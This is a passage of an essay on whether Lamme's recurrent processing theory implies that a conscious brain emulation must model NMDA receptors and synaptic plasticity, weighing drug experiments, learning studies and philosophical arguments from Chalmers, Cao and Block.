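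The single-neuron simulations do include the block, and its voltage dependence probably matters a good deal there, since the ELM neuron did much worse with a simpler non-linear step. But the ELM neuron also shows that something other than a receptor can produce the effect. It doesn't fit neatly into the four degrees of synaptic detail, because its inputs fade over time and interact, which is more than generic connections do, but it has no receptor kinetics.

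Even generic connections can imitate slow currents if the modeller adds extra units. A unit with a time constant of 5 ms that excites itself with a gain of 0.95 behaves like one with a time constant of 100 ms. Beniaguev's more elaborate seven-layer network, which consists of weighted sums and simple non-linear units, imitated a neuron full of NMDA receptors. With the extra units, however, the model's units no longer correspond one to one with neurons. A model with exactly one simple unit for each neuron and one fixed strength for each synapse has no obvious place for the missing dynamics.

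Such substitutes also have a limited range. Spieler's artificial neuron learned from a simulation with normally working NMDA receptors. It has no setting for how many of them are blocked, so it could not predict the effect of ketamine without new training data. It also leaves out the calcium that enters through NMDA receptors and helps to change the strength of synapses. A simulated visual cortex could perhaps omit both receptor blockade and calcium if it only had to process one picture as a real cortex does. A model meant to learn from visual input would need to include the calcium or some rule with the same effect.

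## What recurrent processing theory says about receptors and plasticity

A model can imitate slow, voltage-dependent currents without containing a receptor, so it matters whether Lamme's theory requires the receptor itself or only what the receptor does. Lamme has written little about receptors and more about plasticity, but it is often hard to tell whether he regards plasticity as part of conscious experience or as one of its effects.

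### NMDA receptors as a "possibly"

In 2022 the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness held a public debate between defenders of rival theories, where Lamme defended recurrent processing theory. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), which Lamme co-authored, describes the debate and includes a table in which the defenders listed their theories' commitments.

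Lamme's entry describes the theory's metaphysics as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of its material. According to a note, the relevant functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". They include grouping the parts of an image, combining them into one percept and inferring what is not directly visible, as when people see an illusory triangle.

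NMDA receptors come last in the list of neural features, after the effects of feedback, magnetic stimulation, masking and anaesthesia. Their activation by recurrent processing is described as "possibly selective". Perceptual learning, a lasting improvement in seeing that comes with practice, is listed under computational features, also with the qualifier "possibly". Lamme's longer summary in the same paper mentions neither NMDA receptors nor perceptual learning.

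The table's wording about NMDA receptors also differs from the hypothesis that the drug experiments tested, which was that feedback needs these receptors. According to the table, recurrent processing activates them, which could be true even if feedback worked normally without them. Removing the receptors would then prevent their later effects, such as changes to synapses, but not recurrent processing.

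The entry also allows that the basic mechanisms of experience might extend as far as insects. Insects have no cortex, and their brains use acetylcholine, not glutamate, for most fast excitation. They do have NMDA receptors, but a theory that required AMPA receptors for feedforward signals and NMDA receptors for feedback would fit them badly.

### What Lamme wrote earlier

In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme proposed that we could define consciousness as recurrent processing. This sounds stricter than the 2025 entry, because a definition allows no exceptions. If recurrent processing instead only happens to carry out the functions in most brains, something else might carry them out in another system.

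According to *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, Doerig and colleagues argue that one could "unfold" a recurrent network into a feedforward copy with the same inputs and outputs. The copy is not conscious under the 2006 definition, but it is as conscious as the original under a functionalism that counts only inputs and outputs. Lamme probably means something in between, since his 2025 entry describes the key computation as interactions between units that represent individual features, and an unfolded network may have no such interactions. None of these readings mentions a particular receptor.

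The 2006 paper mentions NMDA receptors in a list of open questions. Lamme wrote that studying the molecular mechanisms that sustain recurrent processing, such as NMDA activation, might deepen our understanding of why it gives rise to experience, and he cited Flohr's work on anaesthesia. In the same list he asked whether prolonged activity in high-level neurons might be enough for experience without any recurrence. To test this, he suggested recording from face-selective neurons while a magnetic pulse interrupted feedback to V1. So in 2006 he had not settled which aspect of recurrent processing matters or which receptors it needs.

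By 2015, Lamme had experimental results to cite. In *The Crack of Dawn*, he took the effects of APV on figure-ground modulation in monkeys and of ketamine on texture perception in people as signs that feedback and horizontal connections use the molecular machinery of plasticity. That inference is weaker than it looks, because an NMDA antagonist blocks the receptors' current as well as the calcium that changes synapses. If figure-ground modulation weakens as soon as the drug arrives, the lost current is enough to explain it, and the result doesn't show whether the modulation is related to learning.

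*Laminar Specificity of the Auditory Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, a modelling study of hearing, classes recurrent processing theory as a network-level theory that is not meant to describe what happens in neurons or cortical columns. This is a fair description of the theory's core, though Lamme has clearly hoped for a molecular account.

### Loops too simple to be conscious

A theory that requires only recurrence for consciousness implies that a very wide range of systems are conscious. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states the hypothesis that any system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Two neurons that excite each other would then be conscious, and so would many simple electronic circuits.

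In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), Lamme noted that many theories seem to imply a high degree of panpsychism, the view that all beings, or even lifeless objects, have experience. He asked whether we should accept that or look for a "missing ingredient" that would set a lower limit on which beings and devices are conscious.

Requiring plasticity or NMDA receptors would do little to limit which recurrent systems count as conscious. Two neurons in a dish can have NMDA receptors at the synapses between them, and those synapses can strengthen with use. A programmer can add a learning rule to a loop of two simulated units in a few lines of code. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the bare loop conscious will probably find it almost as absurd once the loop can learn.

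Requirements for size and complexity would exclude more systems. However, according to *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?*, Doerig and colleagues object that such requirements are arbitrary, because theorists add them to get the answer they want about small networks when the theory itself should have predicted it. This objection applies less to plasticity, because Lamme was already writing about it in 2006 for other reasons. He would still need to explain why a loop that changes its synapses should feel like something when an otherwise identical loop does not.

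Lamme had tentatively considered a more physical limit in 2015. He cited work on patients with severe brain damage in which neural signals shared over distances of 10 cm or more indicated consciousness, and wondered in a footnote whether a piece of cortex that size, kept alive in a dish, might be conscious. In another footnote he suggested that the exchange of information might have to take place at a particular scale of time and space. If so, the same exchange would produce no experience if it ran much more slowly, as in plants, much faster, as in a supercomputer, or over a much smaller space, as in a microchip.

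This speculation appears only in a footnote, but it is the least functionalist claim in these papers. If distances of centimetres matter in themselves, no amount of synaptic detail would make up for running a brain model on a chip. The speculation is hard to reconcile with the 2025 entry, unless the distances and delays matter only because of what they let the network do.

### How recurrent processing could leave a trace

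Lamme's main argument about plasticity appears in the 2006 paper. He leaves out most of the molecular steps, which are standard physiology. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. The feedforward sweep passes through each level of visual cortex in about 10 ms. Feedback arrives while the lower neurons are still active, so connected neurons stay active together.
2. This meets the condition that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed for learning, that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active at the same time.
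3. NMDA receptors can detect the coincidence because of their magnesium block.
4. Calcium enters through the open channels and activates enzymes that change the synapse, for example by adding AMPA receptors.
5. Stimuli that evoke recurrent processing therefore change the brain, while stimuli that evoke only the feedforward sweep have no lasting effect.

Lamme concluded from this that "we need consciousness to learn". But he first used the argument in the paper to argue that recurrence, rather than the involvement of frontal and parietal areas, makes the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. He argued that recurrent processing has a special consequence wherever in the cortex it happens, whereas neurons at the front of the head fire spikes just like those at the back.

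The argument's weak point is its contrast between recurrent processing and the feedforward sweep, because Hebb's condition does not separate the two. Many synapses in the cortex grow stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 ms before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A sweep that takes 10 ms per level produces the firing order that strengthens feedforward synapses.

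The sweep and feedback may still differ in how much calcium they let in. Suppose the sweep holds a neuron at −50 mV for 50 ms, and feedback then holds it at −45 mV for another 200 ms, with the same number of NMDA channels open throughout. By the Jahr and Stevens formula, the unblocked fraction is about 14% during the sweep and 18% during feedback. Multiplying each fraction by the driving force and the duration shows that feedback lets in nearly five times as much charge as the sweep. If calcium makes up a constant share of the current, the neuron takes in almost six times as much calcium in total as it would from the sweep alone.

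That could matter a great deal, because a synapse usually strengthens only when calcium is high enough. But a moderate rise in calcium tends to weaken synapses, which is also a lasting change. The physiology therefore supports the claim that recurrent processing changes synapses more than the feedforward sweep does, or in a different direction, but not the claim that the sweep causes no lasting change.

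### Accompaniment, function or constitution

When Lamme links consciousness to plasticity, he might mean that plasticity usually accompanies conscious processing, that it explains what conscious processing is for, or that it constitutes experience. On the last reading, a brain whose synapses could not change would feel nothing.

The 2006 paper clearly supports accompaniment, and it contains a prediction that goes a little further. Lamme reasoned that if recurrent processing always brings both experience and plasticity, people should learn about stimuli as they appear rather than as they physically are. For instance, they should learn the colour they see rather than the wavelength that reaches the eye, which can change with the lighting while the colour looks the same. He expected this to hold even when people could not report what they had learned.

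In *The Crack of Dawn*, Lamme emphasises the function of conscious representations and gives them three properties. They depend on recurrent processing that extends over space and time, they arise when no single specialised module can do the job, and they trigger plasticity. He calls the last the LEARN property. On this account, a hard visual problem first needs slow, conscious processing. If the problem keeps coming up, the brain builds connections dedicated to it and can then solve it quickly and unconsciously.

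Motor skills such as driving fit this description well, but vision may not. Caspar Schwiedrzik, Wolf Singer and Lucia Melloni reported in 2009 that practice with masked shapes made people more aware of the shapes as well as more accurate. Lamme could reply that practice speeds up the early steps and leaves more time for recurrent processing before the mask interrupts it. Even so, practice increased awareness of the shapes, whereas the LEARN property would lead one to expect a decrease.

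The case that plasticity partly constitutes consciousness is weaker. Under the LEARN property, conscious representations evoke plasticity, which would normally make plasticity an effect of consciousness. But Lamme concludes by proposing that we treat all three properties as defining characteristics of consciousness, much as zoologists define mammals by how they breathe and reproduce. *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness*, a blog post about Lamme's papers, presents greater plasticity as his answer to what makes recurrent processing conscious, and objects that this turns consciousness into the ability to remember.

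Axel Cleeremans does treat learning as constitutive of experience. According to his Radical Plasticity Thesis (Cleeremans 2011), experiences occur only in beings that have learned to know that they have certain internal states, and to care about some more than others. This requirement concerns the system's history, so a brain that had already done the learning might meet it even if its synapses no longer changed. The constitutive reading of Lamme would require plasticity during the experience itself, which is a stronger requirement and easier to test.

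### A tenth of a second and half a minute

One test is to compare how long the two processes take. The synaptic times in the table are typical of hippocampal slices, where researchers have studied lasting synaptic change most closely. These times vary with the synapse and the kind of stimulation.

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| V1 neurons start to fire | 40 ms after the picture appears |
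| Figure-ground modulation begins | 100 ms after the picture appears |
| Calcium enters through NMDA channels | Within tens of milliseconds of the coincident activity |
| Strengthening becomes measurable | A few seconds after the activity |
| Strengthening reaches its full size | About half a minute after the activity |
| Strengthening comes to depend on new proteins | Hours after the activity |

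If Lamme is right that recurrent processing is enough for experience, a person sees the textured square within a few tenths of a second, before any synapse has finished the kind of change that the plasticity argument is about. The finished change could be part of the experience only if the experience came seconds later, but people can press a button and describe what they saw well before then.

A defender of the constitutive reading could say that experience depends only on the start of the plasticity process. Calcium is already entering while figure-ground modulation develops, and Lamme does write that conscious representations evoke plasticity *mechanisms*. Timing can't refute this version. But experience would then depend on calcium and enzymes that have not yet changed how any neuron responds, and a functionalist would have trouble saying what function they serve at that moment.

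Short-term plasticity is fast enough. A second spike 20 ms after the first often produces a noticeably larger or smaller response, largely because the sending neuron releases a different amount of glutamate. But this plasticity mostly doesn't need NMDA receptors, and the feedforward sweep causes it too, so it can't distinguish conscious from unconscious processing.

### Learning from things people did not see

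Several experiments seem to show that people learn from stimuli they did not consciously see. If they do, plasticity does not constitute experience, and we do not need consciousness to learn.

In 2001 Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki had volunteers pick out letters in the centre of a screen while dots moved in the background. Only 5% of the dots moved in a consistent direction, too few for the volunteers to tell the direction. After weeks of this task, the volunteers were better at judging that direction when more of the dots moved together. Lamme cited this experiment in 2006 to support the plasticity argument. He regarded it as learning without attention, and on his theory people can consciously see what they do not attend to.

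That interpretation is hard to sustain, because the volunteers could not identify the direction even when they tried. A better defence is that they did see moving dots. The dots presumably evoked some recurrent processing, and perhaps that was enough for the brain to learn a direction too faint to report.

A 2009 experiment by Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Watanabe makes this defence harder to maintain. They showed volunteers striped patches in one eye while bright, flickering patterns in the other kept the stripes invisible, a method called continuous flash suppression. The volunteers had gone without food and water for several hours, and they regularly received a drop of water when the stripes had one particular orientation. They got better at recognising that orientation, but only with the eye that had been shown it.

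This is a problem for Lamme by his own standards. In *The Crack of Dawn* he lists continuous flash suppression among the safest ways to ensure that conscious vision is absent. He also points out that many studies using the method do not properly control for people's willingness to say they saw something, so participants may have glimpsed the stripes a few times without reporting it. But the orientations were equally hidden, and reward still made a difference between them. In an earlier experiment with moving dots, Seitz and Watanabe likewise found that people learned only the direction that coincided with the target letters. In these cases, plasticity seems to depend more on a signal of reward or success than on conscious sight.

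Lamme concedes that the link between consciousness and learning is controversial, and says the important question is whether such people lack experience of the stimulus or only attention and access to it. Julia Meuwese, Lamme and others tried to answer it in 2013, in an experiment separate from their ketamine trial. They showed volunteers textured figures, either making them invisible with a mask or leaving them visible while the volunteers were busy with another task and did not notice them. A day later, both the EEG and a detection task showed signs of learning from the unattended figures but not from the masked ones.

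This is what Lamme's theory predicts, and it is the best evidence for the accompaniment claim, but it has two limitations. The effect on detection appeared only when the volunteers were told whether their answers were right. A mask also cuts neural activity short, so the masked figures may have produced no learning because they evoked too little activity of any kind. The water experiment suggests that an unseen stimulus can produce learning if something else compensates for the weak activity.

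Together, the experiments make it likely that conscious processing helps visual learning but isn't necessary for it. If so, plasticity in visual cortex is not enough for experience, though experience might still need plasticity.

### Experience without lasting memory

People with severe amnesia seem to show that someone can be conscious without forming lasting memories of events. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hold a conversation and describe what was in front of him, but he forgot new events within minutes. Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985, repeatedly wrote in his diaries that he had just woken up for the first time. Hardly anyone doubts that both men were conscious during the moments they later forgot.

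So experience does not require a memory that the person can later recall. Lamme's argument depends on this. In an experiment he describes, volunteers attended to letters surrounded by textured squares. About half said afterwards that they had not seen the squares, although their brain signals showed recurrent processing of them. Lamme argues that they may have seen the squares and forgotten them. The blog's objection that he equates consciousness with remembering therefore misses part of his position, because a synapse can change without leaving a memory the person can recall.

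For the same reason, amnesia does not refute the constitutive claim. Molaison's operation left his visual cortex in place, and amnesia spares many kinds of learning. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Molaison got better over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of doing it before. Elizabeth Warrington and Lawrence Weiskrantz showed amnesic patients drawings with most of the lines missing. With practice, the patients could name the objects from fewer fragments, and they kept some of this improvement on later days. Their brains were evidently still changing in response to what they saw.

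Testing whether lasting synaptic change is part of recurrent processing would require a visual cortex that keeps working while its synapses stay fixed. NMDA antagonists can't provide one because they block the current as well as the calcium. A drug that blocks CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium activates and that many synapses need to strengthen, comes closer because it acts after the channel has opened. If such a drug in a monkey's V1 prevented perceptual learning but left figure-ground modulation and detection intact, lasting change would be an effect of recurrent processing rather than part of it. Lamme's 2006 definition predicts that result, since recurrent processing would still occur.

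## Whether the theory requires emulations to model receptors

The simplest case for putting NMDA receptors into an emulation is a short argument:

1. Conscious vision needs recurrent processing.
2. In the cortex, recurrent processing depends on NMDA receptors.
3. Therefore, an emulation that sees consciously must model NMDA receptors.

The first premise comes from Lamme's theory. The second overstates the evidence, since volunteers had vivid dreams under ketamine, and memory activity in prefrontal cortex also depends on AMPA receptors. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about cortex and the conclusion is about a computer program.

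The same form of argument fails for cameras. A sharp image requires something that focuses light, and in the eye this depends on certain proteins in the cornea and lens. Cameras don't need those proteins because glass can focus light too.

The missing premise is that nothing else could perform the receptor's function. None of the drug experiments tests this. When Self and colleagues injected APV into monkey V1, the drug blocked NMDA current and nothing replaced it. To show that the receptor is irreplaceable, someone would have to supply a substitute and find that it wasn't enough. Saad argues similarly in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many views that tie consciousness closely to biology leave out the kind of link that would settle whether an AI could be conscious.

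A conscious emulation would have to model NMDA receptors only if experience depends on how a system is organised at the scale of receptors. If consciousness needs the receptors themselves, modelling them won't help, because the emulation contains only numbers that represent them. If it needs only what the receptors do, any code that does the same will serve. If experience does depend on organisation at that scale, a conscious program would need a separate part for each group of receptors, though the part could be made of anything. Lamme's published list of commitments includes nothing like this.

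### Four readings of the theory

How much an emulation must include depends on what recurrent processing theory means by recurrent processing. The table gives four readings.

| Reading | What conscious vision needs | Synaptic detail required |
|---|---|---|
| Any loop | Signals that return to earlier stages | Generic connections |
| Right dynamics | Loops in which feedback has the right timing and amplifies active neurons | Receptor kinetics, or any code that produces similar currents |
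| Learning | Loops whose activity also changes their synapses | A plasticity rule |
| Biological mechanism | Loops made of living synapses, or of something that works physically as they do | No software is enough |

The first three readings assume functionalism. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that even if a program reproduced everything in a brain that matters for behaviour, it wouldn't follow that the program is conscious unless consciousness depends only on function. Kent adds that we don't yet know whether a description of the brain's neurons and synapses is detailed enough even to explain what the brain does.

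### Three changes to a simulated V1

A hypothetical emulation of a macaque's V1 includes enough of the higher areas to send it feedback. The wiring and synaptic strengths are correct, and the excitatory synapses have both AMPA and NMDA currents. When the emulation is shown Lamme's textured square, figure-ground modulation appears in its V1 neurons after about 100 ms.

In monkeys, the NMDA blocker APV slightly reduced the visual response and weakened figure-ground modulation. If the emulation's NMDA current in V1 were set to zero and nothing else changed, its first response, at about 40 ms, should therefore be almost intact, because magnesium would normally still be blocking most of the NMDA channels at that point. The later figure-ground modulation should be weak.

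This prediction could be wrong for two reasons. First, the monkeys received a small injection, whereas this change removes the current throughout V1, and a wider infusion of APV in cats substantially reduced ordinary visual responses. Second, the change also removes the current from inhibitory neurons, and a similar effect may be why ifenprodil raised the visual response in monkeys. The emulation's builders could investigate by removing the current only at feedback synapses or only on inhibitory neurons, which no drug can do.

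Next, put back a current that represents no receptor. Each incoming spike raises a number, s, which then decays with a time constant of 100 ms. The synapse adds this current to the neuron:

current = s × (17.1 + 0.2V)

V is the neuron's voltage in millivolts. The formula is a straight line with no term for glutamate, magnesium or channels, but it follows the NMDA current closely over the voltage range that matters most.

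| Voltage of receiving neuron | NMDA current (arbitrary units) | Substitute current (same units) |
|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| −60 mV | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| −50 mV | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| −40 mV | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| −20 mV | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| 0 mV | 0 | 17.1 |

Between −70 and −40 mV, the substitute is never off by more than about 7%, so figure-ground modulation should return almost in full. The substitute is badly wrong nearer to 0 mV, which would matter in a thin dendrite during an NMDA spike, but a table of stored values could reproduce the whole curve. The substitute also can't respond to a change in magnesium. If magnesium doubled to 2 mM, the NMDA current at −40 mV would fall from 9.2 to 5.2, while the substitute's current would stay at 9.1.

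One could loosely count anything with the same current as a model of the receptor. The argument's conclusion may then be true, but it would require only a current of a certain shape.

The third change starts again from the complete emulation and freezes every synapse at its present strength. The response to the next picture should hardly change, because lasting changes in strength take seconds to appear. But the frozen emulation would not improve over days of practice as a monkey does. Rosa Cao, a philosopher of neuroscience, accepts in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that we may perhaps ignore plasticity over hundreds of milliseconds, but warns that even then some self-modification may matter for adaptation and for keeping the system stable.

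### What each reading implies

The next table shows whether each version of the emulation could consciously see the square.

| Version | Any loop | Right dynamics | Learning | Biological mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No NMDA current | Yes | Doubtful | Only if learning continues | No |
| Substitute current | Yes | Yes | Only if learning continues | No |
| Frozen synapses | Yes | Yes | No | No |

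The best support for the any-loop reading comes from *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. Its working hypothesis is computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The report derives properties to look for in AI systems from theories of consciousness. From Lamme's theory it derives algorithmic recurrence, the repeated application of the same operation. For example, a loop that starts at 1 and repeatedly halves its last value and adds 1 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. A chain of identical layers, each of which halves its input and adds 1, produces the same numbers although no signal returns to an earlier layer. Both systems are algorithmically recurrent, a property that doesn't require modelling receptors.

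Algorithmic recurrence is a weak requirement by itself. An anaesthetised cortex still has its feedback connections and some horizontal interactions continue, so loops alone can't be enough for consciousness. Butlin, Long and colleagues therefore list a second property, that the system produces organised, integrated representations of what it perceives. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, also describes function broadly. A robot whose subsystems divide the visual world into objects, store memories and monitor its own states, among other things, would probably be similar enough to us even if the details differed.

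With this addition, the theory no longer clearly implies that the emulation without NMDA current is conscious. The emulation meets the theory's conditions only if it still separates the square from the background. The weakened feedback might leave the picture unorganised, in which case any change that restored the organisation would be enough to fix it.

The dynamics reading can't give a definite answer about the emulation that lacks NMDA current either, because Lamme's theory sets no minimum strength for recurrent processing. In the toy neuron used earlier to interpret the APV results, blocking NMDA receptors reduced the difference in firing rate between figure and background from about 25 spikes per second to 16. That drop might make the square look fainter, make it vanish or leave experience unchanged.

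In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) defends an extreme version of the dynamics reading. Mitelut proposes training a network on recordings of an animal's brain and behaviour until it predicts both accurately. Such a network may not need to represent synapses. Mitelut's central conjecture is that conscious states depend on the sequence of neural activity and not on what causes it. As evidence, Mitelut cites operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation of the brain evoked emotions, images or the desire to act.

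These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the current only starts the activity. Living circuits then carry it on, probably with plenty of feedback. A test of the conjecture would have to impose the whole sequence from outside while preventing the neurons from influencing one another. Mitelut's conjecture implies that the experience would survive this, while Lamme's theory implies that it would not, because the neurons would no longer be interacting. A defender of Lamme's theory can therefore accept the substitute current, which leaves the interactions in place, and still deny that a replayed recording is conscious.

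### Saving up the changes

The learning reading has some support from Lamme's argument that recurrent processing triggers plasticity, but it gives strange results in an emulation. Its builders could store the changes to its synapses and apply them together every ten seconds. Over an hour, the emulation would learn about as much as one that updated continuously, yet its synapses would be fixed almost the whole time.

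If the emulation is conscious only during the updates, it has experiences only for an instant every ten seconds, even though it describes the square throughout. If it is conscious between updates, synapses don't have to be changing during an experience. A defender of the theory could reply that storing the list of changes is the beginning of plasticity, and that this is enough for consciousness. But then an emulation that stored the list and never applied the changes would also be conscious, even though it would never learn anything.

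The problem is less serious if learning is only a sign of consciousness, or part of its purpose. The frozen emulation could then see the square without getting the usual benefit from seeing it.

Software also lets the builders separate the NMDA receptor's two functions, which APV blocks together. They could remove the receptor's current but keep a number that tracks how much calcium would have entered, and use that number to drive learning. Or they could keep the current and remove the calcium.

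### Replacing receptors one at a time

David Chalmers's gradual replacement argument is the best-known case for thinking that a substitute would preserve experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, whatever they are made of, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs.

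The argument starts with a person watching a basketball game. Someone replaces one of the person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did, then replaces its neighbour, and so on until only chips remain. The behaviour never changes. Suppose the final system has no experience. Then one of two things must have happened along the way:

- Experience disappeared suddenly. In that case, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, destroyed a whole field of experience.
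- Experience faded gradually. In that case, there was a stage at which the person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, saw the players' bright red uniforms as a faint pink but still sincerely called them bright red.

Chalmers thinks both are implausible. Joe is conscious and rational, and nothing in his brain is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers claims we have good reason to think such people could not exist in our world, but he doesn't call this a proof, since Joe is logically possible.

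The same argument applies to receptors. If the NMDA receptors in someone's V1 were replaced one at a time with artificial channels that pass the same current and admit the same calcium, the neurons would fire as before and the person would still report the textured square. If their experience of the square faded as the receptors were replaced, they would, like Joe, be wrong about their own experience.

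This supports the substitute, but not the emulation that has simply lost its NMDA current. That emulation's neurons fire differently, so it isn't a functional duplicate and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to it. The principle doesn't cover the frozen emulation either. Chalmers requires a duplicate to match the original in enough detail to share all its behavioural dispositions, presumably including the disposition to improve with practice, which the frozen emulation lacks. But the principle concerns only duplicates, so it doesn't imply that either of these emulations lacks experience.

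Chalmers also thinks that, for the brain, the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser level might do. If so, an emulation doesn't need parts that correspond to receptors, as long as each simulated neuron responds correctly to every pattern of input.

The usual reply is that we shouldn't trust Joe's judgement. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a related case in which someone switches a person back and forth between a brain circuit and its silicon copy. If the copy produced different experiences, the person's experiences would change at every switch without the person ever noticing. Schwitzgebel doesn't find this absurd, because introspection could miss a real difference. Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, resists the original argument partly by linking consciousness with vagueness. If there are borderline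 cases of consciousness, a half-replaced brain might be one of them, and so not a clear example of a conscious being that is wrong about itself.

Defenders of recurrent processing theory have a particular reason to be careful with Chalmers's argument, because it relies on a close connection between experience and judgement, and Lamme thinks the two often differ. His entry in Mudrik and colleagues' table lists one potential challenge to the theory, which is that it departs from introspection and report as the "gold standard" of evidence for experience. Lamme's usual examples are people who see more than they can report. Joe has the opposite mismatch, since he reports more than he sees, and someone could accept Lamme's examples while rejecting Joe's case. But it is harder to call Joe absurd if a theory already allows experience to vary without any change in report.

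### What a substitute would have to copy

Cao raises a different difficulty for the replacement argument. Chalmers assumes that a chip could do everything a neuron does, but Cao doubts that anything much unlike a neuron could. In the brain, the processes that carry information are closely tied to those that keep cells alive, so a part that only carried information would soon behave differently from the original. This is a doubt about engineering and physics, and Cao takes no position on whether a perfect functional duplicate would be conscious.

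The NMDA receptor is a good example. The straight-line formula copies its current, but the receptor does much more:

- It admits calcium, which changes the synapse.
- It opens only if a second molecule, glycine or D-serine, is bound to it along with glutamate, and the supply of these molecules varies.
- It passes less current when its surroundings become more acidic, which can happen when neurons are very active.
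- Its subunits change with age, and receptors move into and out of the synapse.

Cao also argues that a unit's output should include changes to its own state, because they affect how it will respond later. By that standard, the substitute current fails within seconds or minutes, when the real synapses begin to change. One could add more rules, such as one for calcium and another for acidity, but each makes the substitute more like the receptor. A functionalist who requires all such rules comes close to the view that consciousness requires biology, though for functional reasons.

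Detailed software can calculate any of these effects, but Cao argues that it matters how much computation this takes. Simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount. Simulating a whole brain at that level might be impossible in the time and space available, even if it is possible in principle. Running the simulation slowly would not fully solve the problem, because the function of many mental states depends partly on how quickly they respond to the world.

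This argument is strong against a simplified duplicate of a whole person over a lifetime, but much weaker against the simulated V1, which only has to respond to a textured square for half a second. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter in those cases. Acidity and the supply of D-serine would hardly change in half a second, so the emulation could treat them as constants.

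Much of the fine detail may not matter even over longer periods, either. Cao quotes a book review by the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who points out that living systems keep their functions stable while their parts constantly change. For example, people can still see even though neurons regularly replace their receptors. The patterns that matter may therefore be coarser than individual molecules. But the replacements are receptors of the same general kind, so this doesn't show that a very different part would work.

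### Block and "meat machines"

The philosopher Ned Block questions whether even a perfect functional duplicate would be conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, separates two kinds of biological naturalism, the view that consciousness requires a biological basis. The first holds that computers can't achieve some crucial function, and the second that they could achieve it and still lack consciousness. Cao's argument resembles the first, and Block's belongs with the second.

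In *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the mechanism that produces it. Electronic circuits and gears can both fill the role of adding numbers. The NMDA receptor's role is to pass current when glutamate arrives at a neuron that is already depolarised. Its realizer is a protein channel with a magnesium ion stuck in it. Most theories of consciousness mention only roles, and Block argues that they have no good reason to ignore realizers.

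Block explained the idea on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape* in January 2026. A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without anything in it turning to ice. Reasoning seems to be different, since a machine that carries out the right computations arguably does reason. Block asks whether consciousness is more like freezing or more like reasoning. If it is like freezing, a program could solve the equations for every receptor in V1 without seeing anything, because no ions would cross a membrane. Even the most detailed emulation would then be no more conscious than one with generic connections.

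Carroll objected that an accurately simulated person in a simulated storm would say they were getting wet. Block replied that the issue is whether implementing a computation has to preserve the mental property. This exchange doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the simulated person's words are part of the role, and Block already accepts that a machine could reproduce it.

Block puts the probability that biology is necessary at 50%. He doesn't think the material itself is crucial, since a neuron that used different ions might be conscious if its mechanisms were similar enough. His view therefore counts more strongly against conscious software than against conscious machines, because engineers might one day build a device that works electrochemically.

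Block points to the mixture of electrical and chemical signals in animal brains as a possible clue to which mechanisms matter. Comb jellies, which may be the earliest branch of the animal family tree, have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. The animals that people consider likely to be conscious all use chemical synapses. A defender of the biological reading could add that the NMDA receptor responds to both kinds of signal at once, a chemical and a voltage.

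But chemical synapses may have spread simply because they made nervous systems more capable. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's article, notes that Block considers learning, which needs chemical synapses in living brains, as one thing they might contribute. If they matter because of learning, a plasticity rule in software could provide it, and the biological reading would be the same as the learning reading.

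The post also objects that every realizer fills some role at a lower level. The magnesium ion, for example, stops current at negative voltages, and the straight-line formula roughly fills that role. Block responds that if we keep going to lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computation. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that consciousness depends on what we find there. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that although simulated biological regulation differs physically from the living process, this difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs the living one.

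The abstract of a 2026 keynote at ESPP, a philosophy and psychology conference, suggests that choosing between roles and realizers is a mistake because the two are inseparable in living, conscious beings. This is true of the NMDA receptor to the extent that its current, its calcium and its sensitivity to the cell's condition all come from one molecule. But the simulated V1 shows that a programmer can separate the current from the calcium. Recordings from V1 can't settle whether experience would survive that separation, because Block and his opponents can agree about every spike and still disagree about experience.

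## What emulation projects measure and simulate at synapses

No project yet measures how many AMPA and NMDA receptors each synapse in a piece of brain contains. Some simulations include both receptors, but their builders set the amounts using averages from a limited number of recorded cells. The largest simulations use generic connections. The main obstacle is a lack of measurements, because simulating NMDA kinetics need not take much more computation.

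### What the field counts as necessary

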